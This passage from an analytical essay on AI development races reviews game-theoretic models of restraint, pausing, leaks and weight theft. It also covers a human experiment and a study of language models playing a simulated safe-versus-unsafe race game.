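The required discount factor is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. A period is the time the other firms take to notice a price cut and respond. If firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, two can sustain high prices if they respond to a cut within about seven years, while ten must respond within about one. Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a permanent price war is also an equilibrium.

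A pause in AI work involves a similar choice between a quick gain and later retaliation. But rivals can see prices more easily than work inside a laboratory, and a price war takes away everything the cheater gained. A developer that cheats during a pause might gain a lead that nobody can take back. Suppose that cheating for one period has a probability w of securing the whole profit permanently. The condition becomes

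δ(1 − w) ≥ (N − 1)/N.

At δ = 0.95, up to twenty firms can show restraint if w is zero. If w is 20 percent, at most four can, and if it is 50 percent, not even two can. The formula for prices therefore overstates how many firms can keep to a pause if a short period of secret work could be decisive. But it also leaves out the danger that cheating creates for the cheater, which makes restraint easier.

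### Two firms that can stop for good

Fudenberg and Koh include that danger in *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. The danger ends once both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning from its existing technology, but earns less as its rival advances.

Continuing for a moment longer raises a firm's future profits by some proportion but carries some chance, the hazard rate, of losing them all. A firm that is level with its rival and expects the rival to advance no further would stop when the hazard rate reached that proportional gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to follow. The same reasoning applies to any number of firms.

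The number of firms can still affect where they stop. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's profit depends on its technology and its market share. With the paper's parameter values, when n firms are level, a little progress by one of them raises its profit at a rate of 0.3 + (n − 1)/n. The hazard rate at technology level t is 0.2e^(0.4t). The row for two firms below is the paper's case, and the other rows apply the same market-share formula to more firms.

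| Firms | Highest level they reach | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 89% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 92% |

The limit never passes 4.7, however many firms join. Adding firms therefore doesn't by itself make restraint impossible, but the restraint comes very late. These firms care only about their profits, and even a firm whose rival had made no progress would continue to 1.9, with a 44 percent chance of disaster. The public would presumably want them to stop much earlier.

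### Late news and doubtful rivals

A firm might learn only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. In a simpler example in the same paper, the hazard rate is constant at 1. If the unit of time is a year, each firm's payoff is worth ten years of current profit if both stop immediately, 1.2 years if both race until disaster, and only 0.7 years if it stops alone and its rival never notices.

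In this example, racing until disaster is an equilibrium if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, a very long delay given that disaster would strike after one year on average. With faster news, both firms eventually stop if they survive long enough, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they wait and go past the limit. The amount by which they exceed it shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

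Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm believes that its rival may be of a kind that never stops, and that news takes two years on average. The outcome depends on the probability that each firm gives to its rival being willing to stop:

- Below 9 percent, firms always race until disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may both stop at once or both race on.
- Above 17 percent, certain racing is no longer an equilibrium. At 50 percent, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most about 4 percent.

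Firms in this example need little trust because the technology is so dangerous. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, they would keep racing unless each thought its rival was at least 38 percent likely to be willing to stop.

When trust is very low, faster news can also make matters worse, because it reduces what a firm loses by continuing until it sees its rival stop. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years or less than 0.6 years to arrive, but not when it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 years.

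### Slowing to the pace of safety research

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh refer to this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where they study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, firms can choose any speed from 0 to 1, and can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading system is more advanced than safety research can handle.

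Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β, and firms discount the future at rate r. If two firms start level with safety research, then for each unit of current profit:

- keeping pace with safety research is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)]
- racing forever is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

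Keeping pace is better if λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh show that if λ is below this threshold, firms don't stay at the safe pace in any equilibrium where they respond only to their current positions.

When λ is between 0.5 and 1, both the safe pace and a permanent race are equilibria. At r = 3 and λ = 0.8, firms gain 12 percent by keeping to the safe pace together instead of racing. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its position and gets only a brief period of safety, or none if the rival is already level with it. When λ is above (1 − g)α, which equals 1 here, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a lead would then slow down for a while even if it expected the race to resume, because the safety is worth more than the lost ground.

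Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the first threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the second from 1 to 0.2. The firms then give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace, so they are willing to keep to it when the danger is smaller.

As with high prices, firms can sustain the safe pace by threatening to race forever if anyone departs from it. The threat is weaker if rivals see a firm's progress only once its system is in use, because the firm can build a lead before they respond. In the example with r = 3, the safe pace survives a delay of up to 0.09 time units if λ is 0.6, up to 0.35 if λ is 0.8, and any delay once λ reaches 1. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their unreleased systems.

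### More than two firms

Fudenberg and Koh prove all the results on pacing and secret development for two firms only, and *Racing to Ruin* does the same for its results on late news and doubtful rivals. Only the limit on how far firms go also holds for larger groups.

A firm's doubt about whether all its rivals would stop probably grows with the number of rivals. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all of them are willing is 90 percent with one rival and 39 percent with nine. The same calculation applies to the pause that any developer can spoil, and it helps to explain proposals to limit the spread of AI so that a pause remains possible. It doesn't show when restraint would break down, because nobody has worked out the trust thresholds for ten firms.

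A developer that is unwilling to stop also matters less if it is far behind and only the most advanced system is dangerous. It then adds no risk until it overtakes the firms that have stopped, although they may worry about being overtaken before it happens. If every lab creates its own risk, as in Gan's model, the unwilling developer is dangerous from the start, but a lab that holds back still removes its own part of the risk.

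A leak is therefore most harmful to restraint if it strengthens a developer that the others can't observe or don't trust.

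## How leakage adds contenders, from 2017

Most of the race models above take the number of developers as given. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined openness, which could change that number. He used the term mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as a developer has them. Rivals can use leaked material in much the same way, although the developer didn't choose to release it.

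### What openness does to a race

If all developers have the same methods, they differ only in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expects openness to bring more developers close to the state of the art and shrink the leader's margin.

The margin matters most near the end of a race. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A leader that is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first, but one that is two months ahead can't. The same problem arises if the mechanism makes the system worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. Bostrom adds that a large enough pool of developers near the front probably contains at least one that would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

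Openness also helps small teams more than large ones. In a model that Bostrom calls too simple to be realistic, building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher has any given idea at a rate of r per year. A group of n researchers working for y years succeeds with probability (1 − e^(−rny))^k. Suppose r is 0.1, the race lasts a year and the AI takes five ideas. A lone researcher has about 8 chances in a million of succeeding, and a group of ten has a 10 percent chance. If someone publishes four of the five ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises to 10 percent and the group's to 63 percent. The group's advantage falls from about 13,000 to 1 to less than 7 to 1. This applies only if developers lack ideas. If they lack computing power, openness favours whoever can afford the most of it.

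Openness can also lower the reward for leading. Developers have less reason to put speed ahead of safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose the race. But this only works if rivals believe the sharing will continue. Bostrom thinks early openness does less harm than late openness, because early ideas would have spread anyway by the time the technology becomes dangerous. A developer could therefore publish now and stop later, but rivals that expect this can't count on a share of the final result.

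Bostrom treats openness about capabilities separately. If a developer reveals what its systems can do and how fast it expects them to improve, governments and the public can prepare. But rivals also learn how close they are, which raises the risk in some versions of the 2013 model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, firms find it easier to keep to a slowdown when they see each other's progress quickly, so a leak that revealed a company's progress but not its methods could help.

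Bostrom tentatively concluded that sharing science and code late in the race could increase existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future. He thought an advantage of openness was that a small group would be less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

### Three effects of a leak

Bostrom's analysis suggests that a leak can turn a laggard into a viable contender, narrow the gap behind the leader and reduce the value of being first. A new contender or a narrower gap tends to increase the danger, but a smaller reward for being first can reduce it.

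In the raffle contest, a leak can make a laggard viable. Suppose three developers have unit costs of 1, 1 and 3, and the prize is worth 1. Given the two leaders' costs, the third developer competes only if its own cost is below 2, so it stays out until a leak cuts its cost to 1.5.

| | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Third developer's unit cost | 3 | 1.5 |
| Its chance of winning | 0 | 14% |
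| Its expected gain | 0 | 0.02 |
| Each leader's effort | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Each leader's expected gain | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Total effort | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Each leader works slightly less, and the rise in total effort comes entirely from the newcomer. The newcomer's expected gain is only 2 percent of the prize, so a data centre that cost more than that would keep it out despite the leak. A leak that helps everyone equally doesn't add a contender. If all three costs halve, to 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the cost limit for competing also halves, to 1, and the third developer still stays out, though the leaders get twice as much done for the same money.

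Copying can raise the risk of disaster by narrowing the leader's lead, even if the number of teams stays the same. In the 2013 model with public information and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team. If copying cuts that lead from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 90 percent.

These percentages are only illustrative. The model measures capability in units of safety, so the second team could cancel a lead of 0.5 by giving up half of all possible precautions. Nobody has measured a real company's lead in that way. The result also depends heavily on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the same leak raises the risk from 0 to 80 percent.

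The 2013 model also leaves out a possible benefit of catching up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behave like these participants, a leak that lets a laggard catch up with the leader could make the laggard more careful and the leader less careful.

A smaller reward for being first can outweigh the effect of a new contender. In the raffle contest, effort is proportional to the difference between what the winner and the losers get. In the example, the third developer's entry raises total effort from 0.50 to 0.57 times that difference, so total effort falls if copying also reduces the difference by more than an eighth. In the 2013 model, the reward would have to shrink much more to offset the leak. After the leak that cuts the lead from 0.5 to 0.1,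 the risk would stay at 50 percent only if enmity fell from 1 to 0.2, meaning that losing to a safe rival would be worth 80 percent as much as winning.

In the extreme case, which Gan considers, every developer publishes its findings fully and at once, so none can get ahead by hurrying.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* against giving up regulation for speed, because technological leads are short-lived. According to Abiri, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that sacrifices safety gets only a brief advantage. This is a good argument if the rewards of leading arrive over many years, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a situation in which they might not. If AI at each level of capability rapidly helps to build the next, one competitor could gain a decisive advantage before its rivals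 catch up. A developer that expects this still has a strong reason to hurry, even if ordinary leads disappear quickly.

### One theft or a steady leak

A single theft closes the gap only temporarily. Suppose a rival is 12 months behind the leader and advances at 60 percent of the leader's speed. If it steals the leader's current model, the gap falls to zero, then grows by 0.4 months every month. After 30 months the rival is 12 months behind again. If it instead steals the latest model every six months, it is never more than 2.4 months behind after the first theft.

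Suppose a rival is a viable contender when it is less than six months behind. The single theft then adds a contender for 15 months, and the repeated thefts add one for as long as they continue. A single theft may still be disastrous if the leader reaches the most dangerous stage of development during those 15 months.

A stolen model could also help the thief with its own research. If it raised the thief's speed from 60 to 80 percent of the leader's, the leader would need 60 months instead of 30 to regain its old lead. But the leader can use the same model, probably on more computers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that developers with the most computing power could run more automated workers, and more capable ones, which might further improve their compute efficiency. The leader could then regain its lead sooner.

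Know-how can leak steadily without any theft. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* notes that leading developers have become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, so improvements in efficiency now spread mainly through employees who change companies. These employees can't take the current model with them, but they may know how to build the next one. *Against racing to AGI* notes that a leader could also lose a substantial part of its lead to operations less ambitious than stealing weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so these slower routes may have mattered more up to then, although a successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

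### How a leader responds to expected leaks

Routine copying makes being first less valuable, as in Reinganum's model. Suppose being first brings a profit of 1 a year until a rival copies the technology, and the developer discounts the future at 10 percent a year. Without copying, the lead is worth 1/0.1 = 10. If copying has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, so that it happens after two years on average, the lead is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1.67, which is five sixths less. As Askell and colleagues observe, a company can also stay close behind the technical leader instead of trying to lead, and leaks make that choice cheaper.

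But a developer that already has a lead may respond by hurrying. If leaks happen every two years on average (a hazard rate of 0.5 a year), the chance that none happens during the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example is e^(−0.25), or 78 percent. If they happen every six months on average, the chance is 37 percent. The leader may then prefer to finish the system while it is still ahead. The expectation of leaks can therefore reduce investment early in a race and increase haste near the end. If six months of leadership were enough to secure the whole prize, leaks every two years on average would lower the prize's expected value by only about 22 percent, so they would do little to discourage early investment.

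A leader can also spend money on security. In the raffle example, the leak cuts each leader's expected gain by 0.07, so each would pay up to that amount to prevent it. Together, the two leaders lose 0.13. If the leak would come from one leader's systems, that leader spends too little on preventing it because it ignores the other's half of the loss and any danger to the public.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) examines how much a defender should invest in finding and repairing weaknesses. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. When both finding and repairing weaknesses are expensive enough, the defender does best to add nothing to its existing security. When either is cheap enough, it invests enough to make attacks unprofitable. Between these extremes, it may spend more on both and still face attacks. In one such case, the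 extra spending leaves its systems compromised for about 60 percent less time, but the chance of a compromise is still one in three.

The effect of security on the number of contenders also depends on which attackers it stops. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and their own employees, but data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable and best-funded attackers. Those attackers, presumably mostly states, are also the most likely to have the chips and staff to turn a stolen model into a competing project. Security that stops only criminals would therefore prevent much misuse but do little to limit the number of viable contenders.

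In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) discuss a scenario in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for governments to see and disrupt each other's work. They doubt that this balance would be stable, and they list protecting both weights and algorithmic secrets among the topics that still need research.

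### How long withholding delays each actor

Developers often defend secrecy by arguing that it gains time. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) asks whose access it delays. In Commey's model, a laboratory has already built an AI that is useful for both attack and defence. Some attackers are sophisticated, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its AI. Others are opportunists who rely mostly on easy public access. The defenders are the many organisations that could use the AI to protect themselves.

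Each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant hazard rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and the chance that it has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). If it has several independent routes, such as theft, distillation and its own research, their rates add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that theft contributes 0.20 to a total rate of 0.95 a year. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the average wait from 1.05 to 1.33 years, or by less than four months, because the other routes would stay open.

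Releasing a model increases a group's capability only by what the group would otherwise have lacked. If the model is worth q to a group, release raises its expected capability at time t by q·e^(−λt). The table uses Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, and assumes that opportunists have no other route to the capability.

| | Average wait if the laboratory withholds the model | Chance of a substitute within a year | Share of q that release adds after a year |
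|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | No substitute | 0% | 100% |

At these rates, withholding delays defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is meant for. Commey proves that withholding gives these attackers an advantage in access exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders'. But if attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release adds almost four times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. Whenever opportunists have no substitute, they gain the most from release proportionally.

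To compare release with withholding, Commey adds up the harms and benefits. In a version where harm is proportional to capability, let θ be the net loss from release if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. When θ is between 0 and 1, release is better if the rate at which these attackers get a substitute exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ), where ρ is the discount rate. At Commey's ρ of 0.35 and an illustrative θ of 0.5, release is better if their average wait is below 2.9 years. If θ is 1 or more, perhaps because opportunists would do great damage, withholding is better however soon the sophisticated attackers would get a substitute.

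The laboratory can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it after a time τ. The head start helps only if the defenders put their protection in place before τ and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at a rate of μ, the probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. With a one-year head start and the baseline values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, it is 70 percent. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), it is 11 percent, and even an unlimited head start wouldn't raise it noticeably.

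At the baseline values, giving defenders a head start of about 1.7 years before release did best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, permanently controlled access in 18 percent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares depend on the range of values tested, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. For example, controlled access did best in 8 percent of combinations over a narrower range and in 32 percent over a wider one.

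Commey chose the values for illustration, because nobody has measured how long real groups take to find substitutes. The assumption of independent routes is also questionable, because it rules out a shock that reaches several groups at once, as happens when someone posts stolen weights online. In the model, groups also don't learn from each other's successes or compete for chips, and each has either full access or none.

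*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also starts after the laboratory has finished its model, so it doesn't cover how a leak would change the race to build the next model. An "adequate substitute" is one that does a particular job, such as finding weaknesses in software. A group could get one quickly and still be years away from building a better model. Commey's rates would therefore overstate how soon a leak creates a viable contender, unless the group already had the computing power and staff to compete.

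## Later models and experiments on AI races, from 2019

Whether a leak makes the next race more dangerous depends on how developers respond to a new rival. The teams in the 2013 model calculate their best response, while the developers in *To regulate or not* copy whoever earns the most. This is a standard assumption in evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population.

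### Developers that copy success

The model has 100 developers that race in pairs. A safe developer finishes in W rounds. An unsafe one is s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s. Each round, the two split a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and a safe developer pays a cost c. The first to finish wins a prize B. An unsafe developer has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to switch to strategies that earn more than their own, although they sometimes make mistakes or experiment.

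Suppose the race is short and the prize so large that nothing else matters. Average earnings per round, in units of B/W, are then:

- 1/2 for each of two safe developers
- (1 − p_r)s/2 for each of two unsafe developers, who win the same prize in less time
- (1 − p_r)s for an unsafe developer facing a safe one, which gets nothing

Two developers would therefore earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/s. But safe play tends to spread only if it earns more than unsafe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires 1/2 > (1 − p_r)(s + s/2), or p_r above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for p_r are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe play spreads and developers earn more from it. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play still spreads, although developers would all earn more by being safe.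 Above 78 percent, safe play spreads.

The supplement to *To regulate or not* extends this to races with N teams. Safety still becomes better for developers when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, but safe play now spreads only if p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(s·N·H_N), where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

| Teams in each race | Developers earn more if all are safe | Safe play spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 33% | above 78% |
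| 3 | above 33% | above 88% |
| 5 | above 33% | above 94% |
| 10 | above 33% | above 98% |

A single unsafe team beats any number of safe teams to the prize, and a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team. Adding teams therefore widens the range of risk levels at which developers race to their own disadvantage, and going from two teams to three widens it most. The result barely changes if a setback also wipes out the safe teams' earnings, because in a short race a safe team that misses the prize has earned almost nothing.

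These thresholds are based only on what developers earn. If each setback also did outsiders ten times as much harm as it did the developer, unsafe play would be better overall only when the risk was below about 3 percent, rather than 33 percent. The range where unsafe play earns developers more, which the researchers call the "innovation zone", therefore doesn't show how much risk the public should accept.

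In a very long race, the prize hardly matters compared with what developers earn each round. With b = 4 and c = 1, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each before any setback, so unsafe play earns more if p_r is below 50 percent. If nobody detects unsafe work, developers that copy their rival's last move can displace unsafe ones once p_r exceeds 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers may therefore work safely even though they would earn more by working unsafely, and the researchers conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

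That conclusion depends on a questionable payoff formula, which assigns no risk of a setback to a developer that copies an unsafe rival, even though that developer plays almost every round unsafely. If it faced the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 50 percent and there would be no range of excessive caution. Monitoring can still make developers more cautious than is best for them, because an unsafe developer loses its earnings from any round in which someone catches it.

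Adding teams to a long race makes safety less profitable because the market stays the same size while every team pays its own safety costs. With b = 6, c = 1 and no monitoring, developers earn more if all of them are safe than if none are when p_r is above 33 percent with two teams, and above 83 percent with five. With six teams, total safety costs equal the value of the whole market.

Any developer in this model can meet and copy any other. Real companies differ in size and watch some rivals more closely than others. Later evolutionary models include such differences, and these differences can change how common unsafe play is, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

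The number of teams is also fixed in advance, whereas in Naudé and Dimitri's all-pay contest weaker teams stay out. In the standard all-pay auction, two equal rivals together already spend, on average, the full value of the prize. A third team that only equals them can expect no profit, so even a small entry cost would keep it out. A leak would then add a competitor only if it put the newcomer ahead of its rivals.

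### How much a small lead matters

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave luck a part. Their model has two states, whose scores are again capability minus safety. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

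The number m measures how decisive the race is. A team with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model with two teams.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, for most values of the other parameters, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. If states know nothing about capabilities, or only their own, greater decisiveness always raises the risk, except where the risk is zero. If capabilities are public, the proof shows only that the risk is higher when the better score always wins than when luck decides almost everything. Luck weakens the temptation to cut safety, as in the smoother race described earlier.

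In these results, the 2013 finding about information holds only in part. States that know nothing are still at least as safe as states that each know only their own capability, but learning their rival's capability as well increases the danger only if the race is decisive enough. In one example, with capabilities of up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Even a race with m = 6 is far from a lottery, since a state that gave up all safety would beat an equally capable and totally safe rival 99.8 percent of the time.

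As in the 2013 model, most of the danger comes from close races when information is public and from weak states when it is private. As luck becomes more important, well-matched states quickly lose their reason to cut safety, while weak states that don't know their rival's strength lose it more slowly.

The Cold War provides examples of both reactions. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was slightly behind. It hurried its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. Most countries that know they are far behind in nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, and the cases concern speed more than safety.

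Emery-Xu and colleagues also remark that safety falls as the number of states rises, although they solve the model only for two. Their formula for winning extends easily to n states that are equally capable and know it. Let η be the enmity and s the safety level that all the others choose. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by εm(n − 1)/n², and winning is worth ηs more to it than losing. The cut also costs it ε/n, as in the 2013 model with no information. The gain and the cost are equal when

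s = n / (ηm(n − 1)), or s = 1 if that is above 1.

The table gives the resulting chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.9.

| States | m = 2 | m = 6 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 63% | 96% |
| 3 | 17% | 72% | 97% |
| 5 | 31% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 38% | 79% | 98% |

An extra equal rival raises risk the most in the least decisive of these races. In the most decisive one, two states already give up nearly all their safety, so more rivals add little risk. If AI races are extremely decisive, a fifth contender should therefore add less risk than a second.

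In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also count, as they might if both states run dangerous tests. Suppose each state's precautions make up half of overall safety. With no information and an enmity of 0.9, each state then chooses only 55 percent as much safety as when only the winner's precautions matter (provided neither choice reaches the maximum). Taking more care still slows a state just as much, but the state now controls only half of overall safety. In the raffle contest, by contrast, developers became more careful when everyone's shortcuts counted, because each developer's shortcuts add their full danger to the total.

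### When a laggard gambles

In a race that unfolds over time, a laggard can wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states whose technical knowledge grows at random. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or it can deploy either a powerful version of the technology or a safer but weaker one. A disaster harms both states.

If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky version unless it catches up. Laggards in patent races give up for much the same reason. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety because it will probably lose otherwise. The leader may then also take more risks to deploy first. Letting the laggard catch up therefore increases the danger if it would otherwise have waited, but reduces it if the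 laggard would have cut corners.

A simplified calculation shows how enmity affects this choice. Suppose that if the laggard waits, the leader succeeds safely, which is worth 1 − η to the laggard. If it gambles, it has a probability p of winning safely and d of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader still succeeds. Gambling is then better if

pη > d(1 − η).

A laggard with a 10 percent chance of winning and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster would gamble if η were above 0.75. If its chance of winning were only 1 percent, η would have to be above 0.97.

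Safety research can also increase the total risk in this model, because a state that would have held back a powerful version may deploy it if researchers make it somewhat safer. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk. This point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states were already willing to deploy.

A leak could thus make a race safer if it goes to a hostile laggard close behind the leader, but more dangerous if it goes to a more distant or friendlier one. Stafford and colleagues model only two states, so they can't show what happens if a leak brings one laggard level with the leader and leaves another just close enough to gamble.

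### People racing in pairs

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 participants recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other company in the game described earlier, where an unsafe round brings more progress than a safe one. Every race lasted at least five rounds.

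In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the safe player earned 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If they tied, they split the points. Anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

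The table works out a player's expected points in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe, rival always safe | Unsafe once, rival always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 90 percent, two players who are always unsafe do very badly. But a single unsafe round carries only a 10 percent risk and is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. Players therefore have a strong reason to be unsafe occasionally at every risk level.

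From the second round on, participants made the unsafe choice 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict unsafe play either. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Of its participants, 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After adjusting for nationality and other factors, the researchers found no significant difference between the risk levels.

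Most clearly, players followed their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence for the effect in the title is much weaker. In one analysis, when both players had just been safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out each player's first choice. When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with a larger lead making an unsafe choice more likely. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance. Players who are often unsafe also tend to get ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from that of habit.

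An experiment with pairs can test how a contender reacts to a rival's moves and to the gap between them, but not whether a third contender adds pressure. If people in larger groups also respond to any unsafe rival, one reckless player could prompt all the others to act unsafely. This experiment also can't show whether people take more care when a disaster would harm everyone, because its setbacks harmed only the player who suffered them.

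### Language models in groups of three to five

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, large language models played the same game. The main comparison covers seven models racing in pairs. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Three of Google's Gemini models were unsafe between 73 and 83 percent of the time. People averaged 56 percent, close to GPT-5.4-nano, but their sequences of choices varied far more than any one model's.

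The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. In each race, copies of the same model played all the companies.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Both models played unsafe more often with four companies than with three or five. The researchers don't claim that the number of companies caused either difference. Each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and the payoffs changed with group size. The companies share a market worth 4 points per round, and each safe company gives up 1 point for safety. If all are safe, each earns 0.33 points per round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four and loses 0.20 in a group of five. A model might play differently in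 a larger group because safety has become unprofitable rather than because it has more rivals.

The researchers didn't run a two-company version that matched the larger races, so the difference between GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent in pairs and its 84 percent in groups of three could come from changes in the set-up other than the number of companies.

It is also unclear whether the two OpenAI models understood the game, because the researchers tested comprehension on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and got expected payoffs right 17 percent of the time.

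The instructions also affected unsafe play far more than the size of the group did. When the researchers told models to act as executives with different appetites for risk, the rate of unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. These descriptions also reversed the effect of position. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano without such a description was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With the boldest descriptions, it was unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last, perhaps because companies that were often unsafe had moved into the lead.

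A proper test of how the number of competitors affects risk would compare groups of two, three and more companies under the same instructions, and keep each company's profit from safe play the same. Researchers could cheaply run thousands of such races with language models to help find flaws in the design. Testing whether an extra rival makes human decision-makers less careful would require human participants, preferably people with experience of running AI projects.

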